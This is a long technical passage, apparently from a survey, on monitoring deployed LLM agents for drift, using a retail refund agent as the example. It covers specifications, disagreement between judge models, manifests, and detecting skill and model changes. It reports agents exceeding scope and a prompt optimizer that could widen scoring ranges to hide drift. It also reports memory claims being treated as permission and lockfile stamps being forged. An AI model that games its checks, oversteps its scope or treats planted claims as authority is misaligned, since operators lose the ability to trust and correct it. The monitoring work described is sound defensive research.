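*b* = (*C*, *I*, *A*, *V*, *G*).

*C* is the context, including the caller's authority and the evidence the agent needs. *I* is the range of inputs. *A* is a class of acceptable outcomes, any of which satisfies the contract. *V* is the procedure for reaching a verdict, and *G* is the operating envelope, meaning the limits on time, tokens, tool calls and cost. An agent that calls its tools in a different valid order has not failed unless the contract requires a particular order.

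The verdict combines ordinary program checks with grades from a language model, and it can be pass, fail or indeterminate. An indeterminate verdict counts as a failure for safety rules, but for quality rules Song excludes it from the pass rate and reports it separately. An operator watching for drift needs that figure because the pass rate can stay level while the language model's grades become inconclusive more often.

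Song moves the operating envelope to its own versioned file when several contracts share it or when its limits change more often than the required behavior does. The retailer can then allow slower replies without appearing to change what the agent is supposed to do. The $100 refund limit should stay in the main specification because it determines who may authorize a payment.

Song's contracts also distinguish missing evidence from evidence that something is absent. In a small test program, two data centers must together supply 600 kilowatts. One has 400 to spare, and the record for the other is missing. Code that uses a common shorthand reads the missing record as zero and reports a shortage of 200 kilowatts. The version written to follow the contract reports insufficient evidence. Similarly, if the order database times out, the refund agent should not tell a customer that the order doesn't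 exist.

The test program contains no language model, and Song constructed the numbers in a second case study to illustrate the method. The two examples make the method easy to follow, but they provide no evidence that agents with such contracts behave better or that their operators catch more drift.

### Extracting rules from an existing prompt

Many operators start with a long prompt instead of a contract. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) presents AgentPex, which uses a language model to extract rules from an agent's instructions and tool descriptions, then uses further model calls to judge traces against those rules. The rules cover replies, the order of steps, forbidden sequences of tool calls and limits on what the agent may pass to a tool. The extracting model is instructed to include only what the text states explicitly. It extracted 68 rules about replies and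 36 about the order of steps from the airline agent's instructions.

AgentPex also predicts a plan for each task. In one trace, it marked an agent down for not rechecking two reservations after canceling them. Because the plan is a model's prediction of how the work should go, an operator should not treat a departure from it as a breach of requirements that people approved.

Sharma and colleagues ran AgentPex on 424 traces from τ²-bench, produced by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini. Of the 58 Claude traces with a perfect benchmark score, 48 (83%) contained at least one procedural violation. Many violations were minor. The most common, which Xiao and colleagues also found, was writing to the customer while calling a tool. It occurred 449 times in the Claude traces. The o4-mini agent had a similar overall score, so a single compliance score for each model would not show that it was the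 only agent to skip a required identity check, which it did seven times.

Sharma and colleagues checked ten extracted rules by hand and found all ten in the source text, but one had lost a condition that limited when it applied. One instruction can also produce rules in two categories, so a single mistake may count twice.

Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, found worse problems when they turned written policies into rules that block tool calls. "Authenticate the user before any action" became a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the two tools that perform authentication. A requirement to get the customer's confirmation ended up covering eight tools that only read data, so the agent would have needed approval to check a flight's status. Automatic checks against the tool descriptions found structural defects in 36.7% of the candidate rules for the airline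 and 13.2% of those for the retailer.

A well-formed rule can still be wrong. During development, Yu and colleagues replayed the rules over recorded traces and found one that would have refused 95.9% of a tool's calls in runs that had completed their task. Checking a specification against a reference sample can therefore expose faults in either one.

A specification can also lose the structure of a policy. *Think Before You Act* (2026) gives the example of an airline policy with four grounds for cancellation, each sufficient by itself. A flat list of separate checks can't capture this because it can't express "or". *Executable Governance for AI* (2025) warns that a compact rule language may be unable to express constraints involving time or probability.

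One safeguard is to translate each extracted rule back into plain language and compare it with the original. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) tests this on policies about who may access which data. A typical error there is a rule that covers a whole patient record when the original sentence named something narrower. Combined with automatic rule checks, the method sent a manageable 75 of 714 sentences to a person and found 26 of the 31 real errors, so five wrong rules would still have gone into use.

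Teams that extract a specification to detect drift should extract it once, have people correct it, and then freeze it. If the retailer extracted its rules from the current prompt every week, a colleague who deleted a rule from the prompt would also delete it from the specification, and the agent would still pass. Mining rules from traces carries a similar risk, because a habit such as skipping the order lookup could become a rule. *Agents as Software* (2026) treats rules mined from traces and documents as candidates for review and "not ground truth".

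### A specification for the refund agent

The retailer might approve the following as version 1.0.0.

| Rule | Approved text | Kind | How to check it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1 | Staff must approve any refund that takes the total refunded on an order above $100, before the agent issues it. | Hard | Refund history and approval record |
| R2 | The agent must look up an order before refunding it. | Hard | Order number in the refund call against the latest lookup |
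| R3 | The agent must tell the customer the amount of a refund and when it will arrive. If its first reply after the refund omits either, one of the next two must supply it. | Soft | Search for the amount and a date; *k* = 2 |
| R4 | Each week, the agent should escalate 3–7% of simple requests and 25–35% of disputes. | Rate | Counts for each type of case |
| R5 | The agent must not pressure customers to accept store credit in place of money. | Needs judgment | Reviewer or judge model, using approved examples |

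R1 refers to the total because an agent could otherwise issue a $150 refund as two refunds of $75. Quan and colleagues look for rules like this, which allow each call on its own but not the sum. The checker needs the order's refund history, since the second request might come in a new conversation the next day.

R4 sets a separate range for each type of case. A fall in the share of disputes escalated from 30% to 17.5% therefore breaks the rule, even if an increase in disputes keeps the overall escalation rate at 10%. Something other than the agent should decide which cases are disputes, because otherwise a change in the agent's labeling could hide a change in its behavior.

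The range in R4 allows five percentage points on either side of 30% because the retailer would tolerate that much deviation even if it knew the true rate exactly. The range is not a margin for chance, which produces a standard deviation of only about 1.2 points with 1,400 disputes a week and a true rate of 30%. The 30% figure came from the trial, but it became part of the norm only when someone decided that it was acceptable.

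R5 is hard to formalize. A program could flag conversations that offer store credit more than once, but it would miss a single sentence that pressures the customer and could wrongly flag three neutral mentions. The retailer can approve examples of acceptable and unacceptable replies along with the rule, and name the person who decides hard cases, since careful readers will sometimes disagree. *PolicyGuard* (2026) describes a similar role for people in a system that reviews contracts against company policy. Legal experts can correct an individual rule, or keep the rule and decide that a particular finding needs no action in its context.

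### Versions, owners and approval

Song gives every rule a permanent identifier. If the retailer drops R3, no later rule may take that number, so a March alert that cites R3 still refers to the same rule in September. References go only one way, from tests and alerts to the specification. Under this scheme, the last column of the table belongs in a separate engineering file, so that an engineer can rename a tool without changing the text that the business approved.

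The version number changes only when the required behavior changes, not when someone rewords a prompt or adds a test. A separate list, the release manifest, records which versions of the specification, prompt, model and tools went into use together. The retailer should also record which version of the specification its reference sample belongs to. If the retailer raises the limit in R1 to $150, fewer refunds will need approval, and the old sample will no longer show the escalation rate to expect.

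In Song's method, a business owner approves the intended behavior, and an engineer helps write the evidence requirements and maintains the tests. For the refund agent, the owner might be the head of customer service. A specification counts as approved only if it passes the review, so its author cannot declare it approved.

The program checks the formulas rather than the sentences the owner reads, so the owner also has to approve the translation into formulas. ContrAgent, from Xiao and colleagues, translates each formula back into ordinary language for people to review. It would translate the faulty first version of R2 as something like "the agent looks up an order before its first refund", and an attentive owner could see that this was not the intended rule.

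Some operators let a program rewrite an agent's prompt to improve its test results. Song forbids such a program to change the scoring criteria. If the program could widen the range in R4 whenever escalations fell below it, the agent could drift indefinitely without leaving the range.

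## When the specification can be read in more than one way

Rule R5 in the refund agent's specification forbids the agent from pressuring customers to accept store credit in place of money. Suppose the agent tells a customer, truthfully, that store credit arrives today and a card refund takes ten days. One reviewer considers this useful information, and another considers it pressure. Suppose also that in one week the agent offers store credit in 1,000 conversations, plainly pressures the customer in 10, and makes the ten-day remark in 40 others. The first reviewer reports a violation rate of 1%, and the second reports 5%. If the second reviewer takes over from the first, the reported rate rises fivefold even though the agent hasn't changed.

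Ambiguity can also hide drift. If the agent starts making the remark three times as often, the first reviewer still reports 1%.

The retailer would probably leave most of this reading to a judge model, a language model that decides whether a trace satisfies the specification. Judge models also disagree with each other, and replacing one can have the same effect as replacing the reviewer.

### Why readers disagree

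Readers can disagree about a specification for at least four reasons, and each needs a different repair.

- A term is vague. "Pressure" has clear cases and borderline ones, and examples can show where the line falls.
- The specification is silent. Someone who received a blender as a gift asks for a refund, and no rule settles whether the money goes to that person or to the buyer. The retailer needs a new rule.
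- Two rules conflict. Suppose the retailer adds a rule that the agent must settle complaints about spoiled food within the conversation. At 3 a.m., with no staff on duty, the agent can't do this for a $140 order and also obey R1, which requires staff approval above $100. The retailer has to decide which rule takes priority.
- Events have overtaken a rule. R1 counts all refunds on an order. If the retailer starts selling subscriptions and files every monthly delivery under one order number, a long-standing customer may need staff approval for a $9 refund. Some readers will apply the words and others the purpose, so the rule's owner has to reconsider it.

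Vague wording matters only if people apply it differently. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) calls a text "consequentially ambiguous" when people disagree about whether specific actions comply with it. The retailer should therefore test its rules on real conversations and not just search them for vague words.

Agreement does not guarantee that a rule is sound, either. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman et al., 2025) used judge models to test 16 models against guidelines that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had published. One OpenAI rule tells the assistant to try to prevent imminent harm, but also to offer only a disclaimer and generic advice. Most models scored badly on it, and the judges marked some responses as violations for explaining how to perform CPR. Ahmed and colleagues blame the rule's narrow wording, since CPR would have prevented the harm. A monitor using this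 rule could raise an alert because an agent had become more helpful in emergencies.

### How often judges disagree

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated requests that force a choice between two values. In one, a user wants a board presentation to promise savings without caveats. Three models (Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) judged 5,000 responses from OpenAI's models against OpenAI's full specification, classifying them as compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous.

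Claude flagged 48.1% of the responses as non-compliant or ambiguous, o3 flagged 35.5% and Gemini 36.5%. Pairs of judges agreed on 67.5% to 76.8% of responses, but they would have agreed on about half if each judge had flagged responses at random at its own rate. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.42.

In one case, a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model supplied it. o3 rated the response compliant because nothing in it was false, but Claude rated it noncompliant because omitting those topics violated the requirement to be accurate. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the disagreements to such differences in interpretation, not to oversights. No judge was stricter than the others in every context, so an operator could not correct for the differences with a fixed adjustment.

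The measured failure rate also depends on how an operator combines the judges' verdicts. In the scenarios where OpenAI's models differed most, all five models failed 9.7% of the time by majority vote of the judges. When one judge's objection was enough to fail a response, the figure was 49.4%. The retailer should choose a voting rule before it collects the reference sample and keep that rule afterward. Its judges would probably agree more often than these did, because Zhang and colleagues designed their scenarios to be difficult.

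Judges also disagree about ordinary conversations. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) had five open models judge 1,000 real chatbot conversations against 56 rules adapted from Anthropic's constitution for Claude. For 20 of the rules, at least one judge dissented in more than half of the conversations. For "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", at least one dissented in more than 85%. Few refund rules are this broad, and only one dissenter among five judges was needed to count as disagreement.

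People are not a perfectly consistent standard either. Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, gave people and models the same detailed definitions of harmful content. On 392 test conversations, three people were not unanimous about non-violent crime in 30% of cases, compared with 8% for three models from different companies. For harassment, the figures were 4.3% and 3.8%. Some annotators had reacted to alarming words without applying the written exclusions. The models were more consistent, but they could still share a misreading.

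The agent also has to interpret its instructions. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested five combinations of model and agent software on 2,208 versions of 69 software-operations tasks, varying how clearly each request identified the action, its target and the possible damage. In 56% to 68% of the runs where the agents acted, depending on the combination, they changed the wrong thing or exceeded the necessary scope. As the target became less clear, the share of actions that were correct and within scope fell from 67.9% to 8.6%. The agents were barely less likely to act when a request put shared or production systems at risk.

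The refund agent would face this problem if a customer with two recent orders wrote "refund the old one". If more customers wrote like this, mistaken refunds could rise without any change in the agent. R2 would not catch them, because the agent would have looked up the order it wrongly refunded.

### The same rule in a longer list

Adding rules to a specification can change how a judge applies the existing ones. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) tested six judges on 500 conversations, using a simplified, 57-rule version of OpenAI's specification. In one conversation, a model told a parent that melatonin was generally safe for a ten-year-old. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when given only the rule against regulated advice, but none when given all 57 rules.

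Depending on the judge, 65% to 79% of the rules showed a statistically significant change of this kind, almost always toward leniency. Liao and colleagues also compared the verdict on the whole list, *Y*(*C*), with separate verdicts on each rule *cᵢ*. They scored a violation as 1, "unsure" as ½ and no violation as 0, and called a judge consistent if

*Y*(*C*) = max *Y*(*cᵢ*).

Breaking one rule should count as breaking the whole specification. Judges' verdicts contradicted this in roughly 10–30% of conversations when the specification had two rules and 40–80% when it had 57. Some of that increase would occur even if a longer list didn't change how judges interpreted each rule. If a judge wrongly flagged each rule 1% of the time, independently, separate checks would flag 2% of conversations with two rules and 44% with 57. The changes in verdicts on individual rules are therefore better evidence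 that context matters.

If the retailer expanded its specification from five rules to thirty, reported violations of R5 might fall even though the agent's behavior hadn't changed. Judging each rule in a separate call, along with any rule it refers to, would avoid this. Telling the judge to work through the full list one rule at a time is less reliable. In the tests by Liao and colleagues, that instruction made three judges more consistent and two less consistent.

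### When the judge changes and the agent does not

A new judge model or new instructions for the judge can change how a monitor reads the specification. This change, called interpretation drift, can look exactly like behavioral drift.

It is hard to predict whether a new version of a judge model will score more leniently or more strictly. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had successive versions of judge models score the same research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was about 0.3 standard deviations more lenient than Qwen 3.5, while GPT-5.5 was 0.45 standard deviations stricter than GPT-5.4 on a smaller set. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of proposals the same score but still wrote a specific explanation for each one, so someone spot-checking the explanations could have missed the failure.

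Zhang and Yang recommend testing a new judge on a fixed set of examples before using it, which takes about 200 calls. If the new judge's scores are only higher or lower overall, the operator can adjust for the difference. If the ranking has changed, the operator should rescore the old material or keep the old judge. A judge that does not separate good work from bad should not be used. Zhang and Yang set the thresholds for these decisions after seeing some of their data, although the procedure later gave sensible diagnoses for two other pairs of models.

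For the refund agent, the fixed set could be 200 traces that people have labeled, 50 with violations and 150 without. The retailer should count missed violations and wrongly flagged good traces separately. Suppose the old judge misses 10 violations and wrongly flags 3 good traces, while the new one misses 1 and wrongly flags 12. Both match the human labels on 187 of the 200 traces. But if 2% of live conversations contain a violation, the old judge will flag about 3.6% of them and the new one about 9.8%. The retailer would have to rescore the reference sample with the new judge before comparing the new judge's live results with it.

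A provider may also change a judge without notice, so the retailer should keep repeating the check. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) mixes human-labeled examples into the stream of new cases and tracks the gap between the judge's scores and the human ones. The agent cannot affect these old examples, so a change in the gap suggests that the judge has changed. Drift is attributed to the judge if the gap triggers an alarm before the main monitor does, or within a set period afterward. If only the main monitor raises an alarm, the drift is attributed to the system under test.

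The check needs a reasonable number of labels to detect a subtle change. Li tested it on simulated streams of chatbot replies and summaries, 60 of each, with a real switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash. With 200 labeled examples and one re-scored for every five new cases, it detected the switch in all 60 chatbot streams and 50 of the 60 summary streams. With 50 labeled examples and one re-scored for every 20 new cases, it detected the switch in 4 of 60 streams of each type.

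In another test, Li gave the judge a stricter scoring prompt. The procedure correctly identified a change in the judge in 110 of 120 streams of chatbot replies. Half of these streams also contained a real decline in the system, which the procedure is designed not to diagnose until someone has dealt with the judge. An operator who receives the verdict "judge" therefore cannot assume that the agent is fine.

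A fixed set also cannot cover kinds of cases that did not exist when people labeled it. *PromptOps* (2026) points out that an unchanged judge can lose agreement with people because users, policies or cases have changed. A recommendation service described in *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) has people label about 300 new examples each week. It compares the judge and each human rater with the raters' majority verdict, and the judge must score within the range typical of individual raters. This range widens when raters disagree more, which avoids holding the judge to a stricter standard than people but makes the check weakest for the most ambiguous rules.

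The human standard can change too. If the head of customer service decides that the ten-day remark is pressure after all, the old labels become wrong, and a judge that follows the new ruling will appear to have drifted.

### Worked cases and precedents

Detailed definitions can greatly reduce disagreement between models. Berlin and Swanda replaced paragraph-length definitions with documents containing decision rules, exclusions and worked examples; the document for harassment was more than 300 lines long. Disagreement between GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Opus 4.6 about whether a user intended harassment fell from 22.9 to 0.4 per 1,000 conversations, a 57-fold reduction and the largest they found. They did not test which parts of the documents helped, so the worked examples may explain only part of the reduction.

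Giving judges examples does not fix a badly worded rule. In the CPR case, the judges had examples of compliant and non-compliant responses and still marked useful emergency advice as a violation.

The retailer can add to its examples by recording each dispute it settles. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that general principles for AI need to be supplemented with human decisions on varied cases. He et al. draw a similar lesson from courts, which follow earlier rulings to keep the law predictable, but they did not test precedents in their experiments. An entry for R5 could contain the conversation, the version of the rule, the verdict, the reason and the name of the person who decided. The verdict might establish that mentioning the ten-day wait once, in answer to a question, is not pressure.

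Precedents can drift as well. The next ruling might let the agent mention the wait without being asked, and the one after that might let it do so twice. Each ruling would be close to the one before it, but the latest would be far from what the owner approved. Reviewers can catch this by comparing every new dispute with the original approved examples and occasionally deciding an old case again without seeing the earlier verdict. Whenever a ruling changes how R5 applies, the retailer also has to rescore the reference sample, or the effect of the ruling on the scores will look like a change in the agent.

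### An "undetermined" verdict

A judge that can answer only pass or fail has to guess about borderline cases. Ji and colleagues used a judge to classify runs in which an agent had not acted as asking a question, refusing or simply stopping. A person labeled 100 of these runs and agreed with the judge on 85. The person marked seven others as unclear, but the judge had confidently classified all seven as simply stopping. The reported kappa of 0.86 excludes those seven.

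Offering the judge a third option may not be enough. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) describes a model that was asked whether installing a trampoline counts as landscaping and gave an unqualified yes to some prompts and the opposite answer to others. It is more dependable to use judges from different companies and record "undetermined" when they disagree. The retailer should also note whether the cause was missing evidence, which requires better records, or an unclear rule, which requires a ruling.

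The retailer can then report a range. With 10 failures and 40 undetermined cases in 1,000 conversations, the violation rate is between 1% and 5%. If the next 1,000 conversations, a month later, include 30 failures and 20 undetermined cases, failures have tripled, but the new range of 3% to 5% lies inside the old one, so the judges may just have settled cases they previously left open. With 70 failures and 40 undetermined cases, the range would be 7% to 11%. The violation rate would then be higher than the month before however the undetermined cases were resolved, although the retailer would still have to rule out chance.

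### Using disagreement to revise the text

Judges can disagree without any of them having made a mistake. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) treats their disagreement as a measure of how much a written set of principles leaves open. Results from Zhang and colleagues support this use. All five OpenAI models failed the compliance check in 0.7% of scenarios where their answers were similar and in 9.7% of those where their answers differed most. The scenarios with the greatest differences often involved contradictory or unclear principles.

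He and colleagues tested whether rewriting a rule could reduce disagreement. They gave one judge model 12 different instructions for interpreting rules, such as reading them narrowly or broadly, and measured the spread of its verdicts on each conversation *s* by the entropy

*D*(*s*) = −Σ *P*(*y*) log₂ *P*(*y*),

where *P*(*y*) is the share of readings that give verdict *y*. With two possible verdicts, *D* is 0 when all the readings agree and 1 when they split evenly. Another model then rewrote the five rules with the highest entropy.

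One of these rules originally required responses to "discourage and oppose" torture and slavery, and the new version required them not to "promote or condone" either. Average entropy fell from 0.265 to 0.027. Most of the human reviewers saw no substantial change in meaning, but the new rule is weaker. A soup recipe clearly satisfies the new rule, but a literal reader could say it violates the original one because it doesn't oppose torture. An operator who rewrites rules only to reduce disagreement may end up with rules that are easy to apply because they require little.

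Berlin and Swanda leave such choices to a person. When judges disagree, software finds the passage that caused the disagreement and drafts an edit, which a person can accept, change or reject. The judges then label the same conversations again to check that the edit settled the dispute without creating new ones. Even after such revisions, three leading models disagreed 191 times on a set of real conversations. Berlin and Swanda checked a sample of these disagreements by hand and found that most of the cases were genuinely ambiguous, with each model citing a different passage of the same document.

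### The case for leaving some rules vague

Some vagueness is deliberate. He et al. note that lawmakers may choose broad standards because they cannot foresee every case, or because a text with several possible meanings is easier to agree on. A rule banning vehicles from a park, for example, is probably not meant to exclude ambulances. Similarly, the retailer might let the agent accept late returns in cases of "serious hardship". A fixed list of hardships would be easier to check but might leave out a customer who missed the deadline while caring for a sick parent.

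This argument is strongest when someone can correct bad interpretations. Courts publish their reasons and hear appeals, but an agent may apply its own reading of "serious hardship" to thousands of customers before anyone objects. He et al. consider ambiguity especially risky in AI systems for this reason.

Vagueness also makes a monitor less sensitive. If 4% of cases under a rule are undetermined, the violation rate could rise by up to four percentage points without leaving the range the monitor previously reported. The retailer can narrow the range by having people decide those cases, but it must pay for their time every week and check that their standards stay the same. That may be worthwhile for hardship and store credit, but it would make little sense for the $100 limit, where a precise rule barely reduces the retailer's flexibility because staff can still approve a larger refund.

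## Comparing configuration and context with what was approved

The server method works for an agent's settings with almost no changes. It is harder to list everything that shapes the agent's behavior and to decide which differences matter.

### Recording the approved manifest

The retailer's release manifest already lists the versions of the specification, prompt, model and tools. For automatic comparison, it also needs to list permissions, memory rules and skill files (written procedures that the agent loads for particular tasks), along with a fingerprint of each file. A fingerprint is a short code computed from a file's contents, usually with SHA-256, which produces 64 characters for a file of any length. Identical files always produce the same code, and changing even one comma produces a different one.

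*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) proposes a similar list, called an Agent Bill of Materials, with fingerprints for the system prompt, each tool and the initial memory. It specifies a fingerprint of the system prompt "at load time", which matters because a server can keep using an old prompt after someone has updated the file.

A manifest can easily leave things out. In *Early Adoption, Use, and Maintenance of the Agent Package Manager*, Lapprakobkit, Tokumasu and colleagues (2026) studied 126 public software projects that use a Microsoft tool for declaring an agent's skills and other resources. In 62% of them, files that the tool managed sat beside files that people maintained by hand. Only 33 projects declared Claude as a target, but the tool had installed files for Claude in 61. Lapprakobkit and colleagues recommend comparing the tool's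 lockfile, which records what it installed, with the files actually present. The retailer should likewise treat any file that the agent can load but the manifest doesn't list as a difference.

The manifest also needs protection. In an example from *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026), a lockfile lists skills in alphabetical order, with a fingerprint for each and another for the whole list. The fixed order prevents a harmless reshuffle from looking like a change. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) describes an installer that stops if a downloaded file doesn't match its recorded fingerprint. Its lockfile also carries a stamp made with a key stored on the same machine. The stamp catches accidental edits, but a malicious program running under the same user account could read the key and forge it. The retailer can reduce this risk by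 keeping the approved manifest somewhere the agent can't write to.

### Comparing live values and reporting differences

A checking program reads the live values at regular intervals, computes their fingerprints and compares them with the manifest. To avoid false alarms, the program should fingerprint the prompt template and check the inserted values separately. Otherwise, if the software inserts today's date into the prompt, the fingerprint will change every day.

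A mismatch shows only that something in a file has changed. The retailer also needs the full approved text so that the report can show which lines differ, when the program first detected the difference, who made the change and whether anyone approved it.

AWS's guidance on configuration drift, a good example of current practice, begins with choosing a single source of truth, because a program has nothing to compare against if the approved values are in a wiki or somebody's command history. AWS recommends storing infrastructure settings as code, which its own tools can compare with the running resources. Those tools often don't cover prompts, safety settings, tool permissions and decision limits, so AWS recommends keeping these in a separate versioned store, with restricted access and a documented reason and sign-off for each production change.

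AWS also advises operators to take regular snapshots of their development, staging and production environments, compare them, and raise an alert for any difference that no approved change explains. This can reveal drift that has built up over months, but only where the environments differ. If someone copies the same unapproved prompt into all three, the snapshots will match, so the retailer should also compare each environment with the manifest.

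Requiring every field to match would produce constant alerts, so the retailer has to sort the fields into groups when it approves the manifest.

| Rule | Examples for the refund agent | Check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Must match exactly | Model version, instructions, tool definitions, $100 limit, skill files, summarizer and its settings, rules for writing to memory | Fingerprint or exact value |
| May vary within limits | At most 20 notes per customer; help pages no more than 90 days old | Approved range |
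| Free to change | Customers' messages, order details, wording of notes | Source only |

### Checking context that has to change

Memory and retrieved documents need to change, so the retailer can check that required instructions are present and that everything else comes from a permitted source. Requiring the agent's memory to match its approved contents would raise an alert at the first note about a new customer, and freezing the help pages would leave the agent quoting last spring's delivery times.

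The first check matters most after compaction, which can drop instructions from the summary. The check is simplest if the software keeps the required rules outside the summary and adds them back word for word, because a program can then search for the exact text before the agent's next action. Wang and colleagues built a separate extractor that collects users' instructions and appends them to the summary. It kept more than 90% of them in each of three kinds of session. Asking the summarizer to look for such instructions was less effective, and fewer than 40% survived in long chats.

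Chen tested a similar defense and identified two limits. The software can preserve only rules it can quote, not rules that are implied. The defense also fails if a recent message successfully impersonates the operator.

The retailer should run the check after any kind of shortening, because instructions can be lost even when the context is not rewritten. When Wang and colleagues kept only the five most recent turns, without rewriting them, none of the instructions they had inserted earlier survived. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that rewriting causes the loss, and cites a test in which agents solved as many programming tasks when old tool results were replaced with placeholders as with summarizing. That test measured task success but not whether instructions survived.

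An exact search fails if a rule survives only as a paraphrase. Wang and colleagues used a judge model for such cases, and its verdicts were consistent with those of a second model and a human annotator. They also tested whether the surviving text still had an effect, by asking the agent's model a multiple-choice question with one answer that followed the instruction. Their measure, effective retention, is

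*ER* = (*c*₁ − *c*₀) / (*c*₂ − *c*₀),

where *c*₁ is the share of compliant answers after compaction, *c*₀ the share when the model never received the instruction, and *c*₂ the share when the instruction comes right after the summary. Suppose the refund agent's model picks the compliant answer 40% of the time without a rule, 90% with the rule restated and 50% after compaction. Effective retention is then 0.2, although the 50% figure alone might suggest that half the rule's effect had survived. The retailer should ask such questions on a copy of the session, so that they don't remind the live agent of the rule.

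For the second check, the retailer needs a record of where each piece of context came from. The security position paper *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recommends logging each retrieved document's identifier, source, author and age, along with a fingerprint of the passage the agent received. It also recommends checking tool results for unexpected fields, wrong data types and oversized text. The fingerprint would show if someone had edited the returns policy on an approved help page, but the check on tool results would miss a change of meaning like the one in the "amount" field.

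Memory needs source labels as well. If a customer writes "I'm allowed refunds up to $500", a later summary of the agent's notes may record this as a fact about the account. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports a study in which summaries kept a claim but dropped the limits that its source placed on its use. This happened in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model. Labeling each memory with how much authority it carried eliminated the resulting unauthorized actions. With such a label, the refund agent's note would stay marked as a "customer's statement", and the software could refuse to treat it as permission.

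### When the file matches but the world has changed

A skill file can match its fingerprint and still be out of date. Suppose one of the refund agent's skills uses version 2 of a payment company's interface to send refunds. If the company retires version 2, the skill will fail even though nobody has edited it.

*Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (Fan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents SkillGuard, which monitors the outside facts that a skill depends on. SkillGuard first searches the skill for 15 kinds of explicit references, such as web addresses, version numbers and environment variables. A language model then adds assumptions that the search can't find and labels each item operational if the skill relies on it, or incidental if it appears only in a comment or an example. SkillGuard raises an alert only when a change affects an operational item, such as a version number in the payment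 instruction, and ignores changes to a number that appears only in a comment about past testing.

Fan and colleagues tested SkillGuard on pairs of skills and changes. In the known-drift test, they gave it the old and new values, so it only had to decide whether the skill depended on them. With the best of five language models, it found 76% of the drifts and raised no false alarms. With the other four, it found between 24% and 62%. It also raised no false alarms on 599 controls in which no operational fact had changed, including 250 in which a value had changed harmlessly.

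| Method | Drifts found | False-alarm rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Searching and comparing text | 30% | 0% |
| Testing every address, version and setting mentioned | 30% | 40% |
| Scanning declared software dependencies | 11% | 10% |
| Extracting assumptions in a single model pass | 45% | 0% |
| SkillGuard | 76% | 0% |
| Running the skill in a complete test environment | 100% | 0% |

Testing every value mentioned does badly because many are only examples or links to documentation. Running the skill finds everything but requires a complete working environment, so Fan and colleagues treat it as an upper bound.

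The 76% figure appears to rest on only 42 drifts, of which SkillGuard found 32. It found all eight changes to web addresses and version numbers, but missed three of nine configuration changes and two of five changes to data formats. Configuration and format details often appear within prose or sample output, so SkillGuard may fail to extract them or label them incidental.

SkillGuard missed more drifts in a live test, where it had to find the changes itself from public sources such as package registries. Of the 49 real skills tested, 22 had drifted. SkillGuard flagged 14 skills, 12 of them correctly (86% precision, 55% recall). Fan and colleagues later decided that the two apparent false alarms were genuine drifts, but one was a redirected documentation page, a kind of change they elsewhere describe as possibly harmless. Of the 35 skills SkillGuard did not flag, 10 (29%) had drifted. An alert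 is usually worth investigating, but a lack of alerts is only weak evidence that a skill still works. The retailer should therefore also run its important skills on test orders.

### Detecting a changed model behind an API

The retailer can't fingerprint its model because the weights, the numbers that determine the model's output, stay on the provider's servers. The API, the interface for sending requests, gives the retailer only a version name and the model's answers. The Agent Bill of Materials allows for a certificate in which the provider links that name to a fixed version, but the retailer still has to trust the provider.

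Comparing single answers doesn't work either. Models usually generate words partly at random, and even the underlying probabilities vary between identical requests. As Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) explain in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, a server processes requests in batches, and the other requests in a batch slightly affect the calculation. Successive requests may also reach different hardware.

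The solution is a two-sample test. The retailer sends the same prompts many times when it approves the agent and saves the answers. Later it sends them again and tests whether the two sets of answers differ by more than chance would explain. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, introduced a version of this for language models, based on

*MMD* = E[*k*(*y*, *y*′)] + E[*k*(*z*, *z*′)] − 2E[*k*(*y*, *z*)].

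Here *y* and *y*′ are old answers to a prompt, *z* and *z*′ are new answers to it, and *k* measures similarity by counting the positions at which two answers have the same token. If the model hasn't changed, old and new answers resemble each other as much as answers within each set do, so the result is close to zero. With about ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for models that had been compressed or watermarked. In summer 2024, it found that 11 of 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models differed from the weights Meta had released.

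Gao and colleagues set the false-alarm rate at 5%. At that rate, a retailer that ran the test every day would get about 18 false alarms a year.

Later tests cost much less to run. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues send the single letter "x" and compare the average log probabilities that the model assigns to possible first tokens. They monitored 189 services hourly for over four months and found 37 suspected changes, but the providers they contacted confirmed none of them. The method also requires log probabilities, which only 23% of the services they could reach through one large gateway returned.

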